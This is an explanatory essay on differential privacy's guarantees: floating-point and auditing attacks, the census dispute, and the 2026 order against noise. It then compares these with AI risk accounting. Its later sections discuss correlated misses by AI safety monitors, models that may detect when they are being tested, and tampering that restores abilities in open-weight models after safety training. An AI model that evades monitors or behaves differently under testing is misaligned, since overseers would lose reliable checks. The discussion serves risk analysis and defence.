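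The formal guarantee for Thresholdout needs far more data than most safety tests have. Under the paper's formula, answering 1,000 queries to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence and a budget of 10, takes about 17 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, and the method still worked. But even a margin of 4 points is too wide to distinguish a refusal rate of 95 percent from one of 98 percent, or to detect a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many items.

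The method also assumes that the holdout items are independent samples from the source the developer cares about, so it doesn't address attackers who choose their own requests or models that detect when they are being tested.

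## What happened to differential privacy's guarantee in use?

Twenty years after Dwork and colleagues proposed differential privacy, its basic theorem still holds. But the theorem covers an idealised procedure with a stated ε. People have to write the software, choose ε and decide whether to use the procedure at all, and problems with the guarantee have arisen at each of these steps.

### Digits that give the answer away

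The proof that Laplace noise provides differential privacy assumes the noise is a real number with infinitely many digits, but a computer typically keeps about 16 significant digits. In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (2012), Ilya Mironov showed that this difference can reveal the value the noise is supposed to hide.

The problem is easiest to see on an imaginary computer that keeps only three significant digits. Suppose the true count is either 0 or 1, and the published value, which is the count plus random noise, is 0.0123. If the count is 0, the noise was 0.0123, which the computer can store. If the count is 1, the noise would have to be −0.9877, which has one digit too many. The closest values the computer can store are −0.987 and −0.988, and these would give published values of 0.013 and 0.012. A published value of 0.0123 therefore proves that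 the count is 0.

With unlimited digits and a small ε, that value would be almost equally likely for either count. On this computer one of the two probabilities is zero, so no ε satisfies the definition with δ = 0. Real computers have the same kind of gap at much later digits, and the usual way of turning random bits into Laplace noise creates more gaps. Mironov found that all four general-purpose systems then publicly available were vulnerable, and that an attacker needed only a few queries. Computer arithmetic was part of these systems' trusted base, as it is for verified software.

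Mironov's fix keeps the output within a fixed range and rounds it to a grid about as coarse as the noise itself. On the three-digit computer, 0.0123 and 0.012 would both become 0. Small differences in probability remain near the points where rounding switches from one grid value to the next, so Mironov proved a new theorem for the computer's actual arithmetic, with a slightly larger ε. Another fix is to draw whole-number noise using exact arithmetic, as the US Census Bureau did in 2020. But in *Precision-based Attacks and Interval Refining* (2022), Haney and colleagues reported that several open-source libraries still had a related flaw.

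### Measuring privacy loss with an attack

An auditor can look for such flaws without reading the code, by attacking the procedure many times and counting the results. Suppose the attacker has to say whether one person's record was in the data. The true-positive rate is how often they say yes when it was, and the false-positive rate is how often they say yes when it wasn't. The outputs that make them say yes are a set like any other, so the definition gives

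true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ,

which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) ÷ false-positive rate).

Every attack therefore gives a lower bound on ε, while a proof gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues found such a case in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). They audited published code for training image classifiers, whose developers had claimed an ε of 0.21 with a δ of one in 100,000. They trained 100,000 models with a chosen example in the data and 100,000 without it. Their attack classified 4.922 percent of the first group and 0.174 percent of the second as trained with the example. If the claimed guarantee had held, the first figure could have been at most about 0.22 percent.

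The measured rates correspond to an ε of about 3.3. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues were 99.99999999 percent confident that the true value was above 2.79. The permitted factor was therefore at least 16 rather than the claimed 1.23.

A weaker attack might have produced a lower bound of 0.1, and the error would have gone unnoticed. Like testing an AI model by attacking it, auditing can reveal errors but can't prove there are none. It works better here because the developers had made a claim exact enough for a single experiment to contradict. No single experiment could refute a claim that a model is "unlikely" to cause harm.

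### What large values of ε permit

Correct software can still guarantee very little if ε is large. For the redistricting data from the 2020 census, which states use to draw voting districts, the Census Bureau set ε at 17.14 for the tables about people and 2.47 for those about housing, or 19.61 in total, with a δ of one in 10 billion. Israel's Ministry of Health used an ε of 9.98 when it released a year of birth records in 2024. Google's reports on how people moved around during the COVID-19 pandemic used 2.64 per person per day. Tang and colleagues, in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), calculated that Apple's system allowed a total ε of up to 16 per day.

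The table shows the highest belief an attacker could reach about one person, leaving δ aside.

| Release | ε | Permitted factor | From one in a million | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google mobility reports, one day | 2.64 | 14 | 0.0014% | 12% |
| Israeli birth records | 9.98 | 22,000 | 2.1% | 99.5% |
| Apple (2017), one day | 16 | 8.9 million | 90% | Over 99.99% |
| US redistricting data, 2020 | 19.61 | 330 million | 99.7% | Over 99.99% |

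In the worst case, then, an attacker who thought a claim about a person had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could become almost certain of it after seeing the redistricting data. Tang and colleagues found that Apple renewed its privacy budget every day, so the daily figures could add up to 112 over a week's use.

No known attack on the census tables comes close to this limit. To reach it, an attacker would have to know nearly everything else in the data and then see an output as revealing as the definition allows. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, work out what attackers who know less could achieve. If an attacker would guess a person's secret correctly with probability p without the release, then for δ = 0 their chance of success afterwards is at most

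e^ε ÷ (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

Suppose ε is 10 and the secret is a whole medical record, which the attacker would guess correctly once in a billion tries. The bound is then about 0.002 percent, which is strong protection even though an ε of 10 looks hopeless in the table.

The theorem also covers attacks on many people at once. Suppose ε is 2 and an attacker would have had a 1 percent chance of guessing each of 1,000 people's secrets. The bound for each person is about 7 percent, so the attacker can expect at most about 70 correct guesses, compared with 10 originally. The attacker is also no more likely to get any given number or more right than if each guess independently had that 7 percent chance of being correct.

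This is better evidence than the failure of known attacks, which Swanberg and colleagues say is a common defence of large ε values even though a better attack could overturn it. Their bound holds however much computing power the attacker has, but it depends on p, which depends on what the attacker already knows. If files stolen from a hospital later narrow the possible records from a billion to a thousand, the bound at ε = 10 rises from 0.002 percent to 96 percent. The theorem also requires the attacker's beliefs about different people to be independent, so it doesn't cover some inferences about families.

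A data holder who relies on this reply therefore has to predict what future attackers will know. Differential privacy with a small ε makes that prediction unnecessary.

### Why the census adopted the method

US law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. In the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Bureau protected them partly by swapping the records of similar households in nearby places. It still published exact totals for a huge number of small areas, and these revealed more than it had expected.

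Suppose only one woman lives on a census block. A table of sex by age shows that she is 36, and a table of sex by race shows that she is Asian. Together the tables reproduce her census record without her name. Someone can then find her name by matching the record to a commercial list of names, addresses and ages, and so learn her race from the census. On larger blocks, the same method requires a computer to search for a set of people that fits all the tables.

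The Bureau tried this on its own 2010 tables. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that the Bureau found that linking the results to commercial data could re-identify more than 52 million people, about one in six.

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Ruggles and Van Riper objected that the Bureau's experiment had no control group. They simulated random guessing and concluded that most of its matches would be expected by chance. On a block where nearly everyone is white, for example, guessing "white" is usually right.

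John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist when it adopted differential privacy, and his colleagues answered with a more detailed study, *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They found that an attacker could verify from published data alone that the reconstruction was perfect for blocks containing 97 million people. For 3.4 million people on those blocks who differed from most of their neighbours, the attack identified race and ethnicity with 95 percent accuracy. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block would be wrong for these people, so chance doesn't explain the result. The 52 million figure probably overstates what an attacker would learn, but the published data did expose some people's confidential answers.

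The other dispute was about accuracy. Noise that hardly affects a county's count can overwhelm a block's. The software also adjusted the results to avoid negative counts, which tended to add people to nearly empty places and remove them from others. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that early tests alarmed many users of redistricting data. Alabama sued in 2021 to block the method but later dropped the case.

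The Bureau responded partly by weakening the guarantee, raising the total ε from 12.2 in the test data published in April 2021 to 19.61 in the final release that summer. States then used the noisy data to draw their voting districts. The Bureau never added noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress.

### The order against noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, prohibited the method. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) declares that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies". It defines noise infusion as protecting a dataset by adding random values to some entries. The order covers every statistical product that the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis disseminates, and it leaves them two methods:

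- Coarsening, which means rounding, grouping or publishing ranges, is the preferred method.
- Suppression, which means withholding values, is a last resort for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

The order doesn't name differential privacy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) interprets the order as also prohibiting swapping and synthetic data, so the order ends older practices too. Journal articles and working papers by Bureau staff can still use noise if they carry a disclaimer. If states require noise in a product under existing agreements on sharing unemployment insurance data, that product can continue until those agreements change.

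Coarsening cannot replace differential privacy's guarantee. Suppose the Bureau rounds counts to the nearest five, so that 7 becomes 5 and 8 becomes 10. If an attacker knows that exactly seven people in a town other than the target have some characteristic, a published count of 10 reveals that the target has it too.

*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that officials still permit probabilistic rounding, which involves chance. When rounding to multiples of 5, a count of 5 would always stay 5, while a count of 6 would become 5 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. An attacker who knows that five particular people are in the count and sees a 10 can be certain that the sixth person is in it too. Describing this method in terms of differential privacy would require a δ of at least 0.2, which is two billion times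 the value used for the census.

The government mainly argues that noise reduces trust in the figures. The Census Bureau cites concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, and calls accurate information the top priority. A Commerce spokesperson told reporters that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products, but did not respond to a request for examples, according to Michigan Public. At a conference in August, officials added that noise is hard to explain to users, and that choosing between detail, accuracy and confidentiality is a policy decision.

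They have a point about the choice, since no theorem determines how much accuracy a country should give up for privacy, and a mayor who learns that the Bureau deliberately altered the town's figures may reasonably want an explanation. But Jarosz and colleagues report that several people at the conference accepted accuracy as a legitimate policy goal and objected that the order dictates methods, which the agencies' experts should choose. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) adds that the order took effect immediately, without public comment.

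Critics also doubt that the order will improve accuracy. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), a briefing from the Association of Public Data Users, argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. Rounding counts to the nearest ten produces a typical error of about 2.9 people, while Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 produces about 2.8 and provides a privacy guarantee. Rounding's advantage is that its error never exceeds five.

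Some critics suspect a political purpose. Jarosz and colleagues point to leaked plans for the 2030 census that cite the order to justify dropping questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials denied any political objective but conceded that they would no longer be able to publish some data they had released before.

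### What the Bureau can still publish

Small places will probably lose the most, because unusual people are easiest to identify there. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. It also says that data on single years of age, which schools use for planning, may be available only in five- or ten-year groups.

The last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and figures for individual blocks only in some areas. Abowd told reporters that most political mapmakers would probably find such data unusable. A return to the 1980 format would not settle the privacy question either. Johnson and Bowen point out in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the Bureau's own simulated attacks showed that the protections of that period were insufficient.

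Early effects have been milder than many feared. On August 4 the Bureau indefinitely postponed its yearly estimates from the American Community Survey, a large household survey that had relied on older forms of noise. In September The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, urged the Commerce Secretary to resolve the delay. The Bureau published the estimates on October 29, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of a systematic loss of data.

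But most of these tables cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, which are the easiest to protect. The five-year estimates will be a harder test because they cover much smaller places. The Census Bureau (2026) announced on December 4 that it was working towards releasing them in January 2027, but they will combine four years of data protected by the old methods with one year under the new policy. The 2029 estimates will be the first five-year release entirely without noise.

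As of early December 2026, the order is in force. The Bureau has withdrawn its earlier research plan for protecting the 2030 census and intends to publish a trial dataset in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 count, though by then the Bureau will have done much of its preparation assuming that the order stands.

Officials say they will still keep answers confidential and will assess the risk of each product separately. They acknowledged in August that advancing AI tools make those risks harder to model. For new statistics, the assurance again depends on predicting what attackers will be able to do.

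The order doesn't apply to data the Bureau has already published. The 2020 tables keep their noise, and the bound on what anyone can learn from them hasn't changed since their release. But that bound would no longer describe people's total exposure if the Bureau made new tables without noise from the original 2020 answers.

The proof shows what attackers can learn if the Bureau adds noise, but it doesn't require the Bureau to add noise next time. People who answer the 2030 census will have no comparable guarantee unless the government changes its policy.

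## Where does the comparison with differential privacy fail?

The Commerce Department could end the census guarantee only by abandoning differential privacy. The same kind of guarantee is harder to give for an AI model, because differential privacy relies on conditions that AI may not meet. The method requires an exact reference case, a number derived from the procedure, a known limit on how much related records weaken the protection, and a mechanism that keeps the attacker from reaching the data directly.

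### Compared with what?

In differential privacy, the reference case is the same dataset with one person's data changed. The data holder can calculate what the procedure would do with that dataset, even though the dataset never existed. There is no agreed reference case for AI harm. GovAI lists several baselines a developer might use, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

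*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the additional risk society faces because of a technology, relative to some reference point. The researchers were concerned that critics blamed models with published weights for dangers that already existed. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia, for example, adds little risk. They ask analysts to describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then to show what the model adds, how easily society could defend against that, and what the analysis assumes. Six of seven earlier studies of misuse left out part of this.

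In their own two examples, from early 2024, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. For the software searches, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

The earlier example of five developers who each record no added risk showed how a baseline that includes competitors can mislead. A comment on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives a less extreme example. In it, three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to build one has a 10 percent chance of having made it safe.

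| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully report that it adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, because the other two would go ahead anyway. These increases add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the actual risk. The commenter invented the figures, but the same gap appears whenever several developers could each cause the same catastrophe.

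A baseline that moves over time has a similar effect. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack would be 1 percent without AI, and each new model raises it by 0.1 percentage points. After 30 releases the chance is 4 percent, but no developer has reported adding more than 0.1 points, because each compared its model with those already available. A developer could also halve the figure it reports for each model by releasing models twice as often in smaller steps. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

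Other industries also use moving baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline can only become safer, whereas a careless competitor can make the baseline for AI more dangerous. GovAI finds it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths.

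OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version GovAI reviewed, is meant to limit this problem. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. But to judge the overall risk, OpenAI would have to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. Lowering OpenAI's safeguards could also increase the risk if attackers hadn't known about the competitor's model, or if they used the two models together.

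A better definition could solve much of this. Differential privacy limits the effect of one person's data whatever the other records contain, so the limits for several people can be added. A regulator could assign each developer the most risk it could add to any combination of the others, which is 72 points each in the example. The sum of 216 is much higher than the group's combined risk, but a sum calculated this way can never be lower than the combined risk. Dividing the combined risk equally, as suggested earlier, would give 29.76 points each.

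Both rules need a fixed starting point, such as a world without advanced AI. That world becomes harder to describe every year, because nobody can observe a 2026 without AI, and defenders now depend on AI too.

### Where the number comes from

A data holder can calculate ε before publishing anything, because ε follows from the procedure. No similar calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe. GovAI explains that such events are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence to work from.

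Differential privacy also limits only the factor by which a person's participation can multiply their probability of harm, not the probability itself. The smoker in the earlier example could limit his risk of a higher premium to 11 percent only because he had estimated that it would be 10 percent if he didn't participate. A developer can likewise prove that ten rounds of consensus sampling multiply the safe models' average risk by at most ten, but still has to estimate that risk. It would help if developers reported the factor and the estimate separately, since a new kind of attacker could make the estimate wrong but not the factor.

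For most AI risks, nearly everything is estimated, and the estimates differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experienced forecasters and AI specialists how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38 percent among the forecasters and 3 percent among the specialists.

A regulator who wants to count such estimates against a risk budget first has to combine them. Suppose three assessors put a model's yearly risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The average is 0.37 percent, the median is 0.1 percent, and the geometric mean, which forecasters often use, is 0.046 percent. A cautious regulator might use the highest estimate, 1 percent. The choice of method alone can change the result by a factor of more than 20.

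A regulator can keep such an account even when the risks are uncertain. If it thinks a model is equally likely to carry a 1 percent risk or none, the probability of harm is 0.5 percent, and it should deduct that amount. Over many models, the errors in these estimates will partly cancel if they are unrelated and not biased in one direction.

AI risk estimates probably share errors. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* says that assessors may set a risk too low if they ignore attackers' motives, and too high if they ignore the obstacles that slow new technology in practice. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* adds that in mature fields, the system under assessment can't subvert the assessment.

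Tramèr and colleagues could refute a false ε by training 200,000 models, but a ten-year risk budget can't be tested this way because the decade can't be repeated. Suppose every estimate in a ten-year budget of 1 percent is too low by a factor of ten, so that the true risk is about 1 percent a year. There is still a 90 percent chance that the ten years pass without a catastrophe, and the budget will then seem accurate. By the 3/n rule for clean trials, showing from experience alone that the yearly risk is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

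Asking AI systems for more estimates may add little evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some answers may have been in the training data, which could have affected the result. Still, when three such models agree that a risk is small, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts.

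A regulator can reasonably count rough risk estimates against a budget to compare risks or find the largest one. The total is then also an estimate, so a developer that stays within the budget has not proved that the risk is below the limit.

### Relatives and copies

Dependence also matters in differential privacy's own setting, as the example of the family with a shared genetic trait showed. For a group of k people, a procedure's parameters grow from ε and δ to

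kε and k · e^(kε) · δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the second figure exceeds 1 for a group of 12, so this bound gives such a group no guarantee.

*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, 2011) used this weakness to prove a general limit. Suppose an attacker knows that a contagious disease has infected either all ten people in Bob's household or none of them, and thinks the two equally likely. A data holder publishes the number of infected people in the household, with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. If only Bob's own record contained information about whether he was infected, the published number could raise the attacker's belief that he is infected from 50 to at most 62 percent. But the true count is either 0 or 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 2.8. An attacker who guesses that Bob is infected only when the published number is above 5 will be right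 about 96 percent of the time.

By the theorem, every useful procedure has this problem for some kind of data. A useful procedure must at least tell some pair of datasets apart reliably. In the simplest case, Bob's secret differs between the two and the attacker knows that the real data must be one or the other, so the output reveals the secret. Dwork's impossibility result relies on outside information to expose a person, while here the relationship between the records is enough. To rule out such disclosures, a data holder has to assume something about how the data arose.

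This also happens with real data. In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal used friendships between users of the social network Gowalla to infer their locations from differentially private answers. They concluded that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments that it needs no such assumption, because it covers data from a person and not all data about a person.

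*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) makes that reply precise. In its example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. If someone altered only Ada's record, the probability of any output would change by at most a factor of e^ε, however closely her genes resemble Byron's. If someone could alter Ada's genes before Byron's birth, both records might change, and the factor could be e^(2ε). Differential privacy therefore limits how much one record can affect the output, while Kifer and Machanavajjhala's theorem is about what an observer can infer, which also depends on everyone else's records.

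To protect related people, a data holder can choose a different reference dataset. *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues) gives the example of several schools that contribute their students' records to a study. Each school might want a guarantee that nobody can learn more about a student than if the whole school had not taken part. The reference dataset then leaves out the school instead of one student. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) describes how other researchers adjust the noise to the strength of the correlations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their version requires the data holder to know those correlations exactly, although overestimating them is safe.

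Copies of an AI model are like members of Bob's household, because they can all have the same flaw. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, one copy fails about every ten days and the company can deal with it. If the same event triggers the flaw in every copy, all 1,000 fail on the same day, about once every 27 years on average. The average number of failures is the same, so the two cases look the same in an account that records only averages.

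Experiments show how little extra copies can contribute. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model forecast together. The correlation between copies' errors was about 0.68. By the standard formula

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) · correlation),

ten copies are then worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6 percent of the time, and a single copy working alone was right 70.2 percent of the time.

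Combining models from different companies in a defence helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. If that pattern continues, the combined models' errors will become less independent as the models improve.

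The AI monitors from the earlier example each miss 1 percent of attacks. If the misses of two monitors had a correlation of 0.74, the lowest figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, about 74 attacks in 10,000 would get past both, compared with one if the misses were independent. The second monitor would then stop only about a quarter of the attacks that the first one missed. That correlation was not measured on attacks, so the figure for monitors could be lower or higher.

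A developer can respond as the schools do, by treating the group as one unit. All copies of a model, and every model trained from it, would count as a single safeguard that either works or fails. A data holder can usually tell which students attend a school, but it is harder to decide which models belong in a group, because models from separate companies may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families can overstate diversity. It recommends measuring how similarly the models behave and checking whether that similarity predicts joint failures.

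### When the attacker has the weights

A differentially private procedure stands between the attacker and the raw data. Filters, identity checks and consensus sampling can likewise stand between the attacker and a model while it runs on its developer's servers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that access rules and filters no longer apply once the developer publishes the weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer can't see what people do with their copies. If someone steals the weights, the developer may not know that a copy exists.

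Theft of the raw data defeats differential privacy too, but a data holder can often avoid keeping that data. A hospital may be able to delete its records after publishing statistics, and in the two-coin survey the surveyor never has the true answers. A developer, however, must keep a model's weights for as long as it offers the model to customers.

After a model's weights are released, any protection has to be in the weights themselves. Further training is a form of post-processing. The noise in a published table survives post-processing because the table doesn't contain the exact answer. But training a model to refuse dangerous requests can leave the dangerous ability in place, and further training can then make it usable again.

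Developers can instead try to keep the ability out by removing dangerous material from the training data. For the removed documents, this gives a guarantee similar to differential privacy's. If the filter judges each document separately, replacing a removed document with another that the filter would also remove doesn't change the training data, so ε is 0. Nobody can use the weights to learn anything about that document beyond what the remaining data contain. But an attacker wants to know how to make the weapon, not what a particular document says about it. The attacker may be able to work that out from the textbooks the filter kept, much as someone can infer Bob's illness from his relatives, or may train the model further on the missing material.

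*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested such filtering along with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content. It found both methods "useful – but not unbreakable" as safeguards for published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly describes training methods designed to resist tampering as promising but still at an early stage.

It is hard to tell how long any of these safeguards would last, because researchers have tested them against different attacks and measured success in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common test and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models with published weights, but passing all nine tests would not bound how well another kind of attack could succeed. In August, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) described it as still unclear whether developers can make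 models resistant enough to tampering to meaningfully hinder misuse. It also found that the technical reports for most leading models with published weights included no tampering tests.

A safeguard that only slows attackers down may still be worthwhile, since it can stop people with little skill and give others time to prepare. A risk assessment should also include the benefits of publishing weights. Kapoor and colleagues list independent research, private use on one's own computer and less concentration of power. They also expect that adapting open models will make the models' behaviour more varied, which could make it less likely that many systems fail together.

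### Which differences could a better definition remove?

The choice of baseline is largely a matter of definition. A regulator could set the same reference world for every developer and use a rule that makes the reported risks add up to at least the total risk. This would stop developers from leaving out risk that they create together, though it would not make the risks easier to estimate.

A better definition can also deal with part of the dependence problem, since a developer can count 1,000 copies of a model as one safeguard. But the developer can't learn from a definition which other models have the same flaw.

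A developer can't derive the probability of harm, mostly because of the harm itself. Whether a model's answer leads to a catastrophe depends on suppliers, police, doctors and the attacker's own mistakes, none of which the developer controls. Specifying the harm more exactly would settle what the probability refers to, but people would still have to estimate it.

Losing control of the weights is also a problem no definition can remove. A statistic about 10,000 people hardly depends on any one of them, so a data holder can hide each person and keep the statistic useful. A model's dangerous abilities are seldom so separate from its useful ones. Much of the knowledge it would need to help with a biological weapon also makes it useful to a vaccine researcher, and it may have learned this knowledge from thousands of harmless documents.

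The comparison works best where the harm comes from a few identifiable records, such as a patient's file or a copyrighted book. A developer can then train with differential privacy, and the guarantee still holds if someone publishes or steals the weights.
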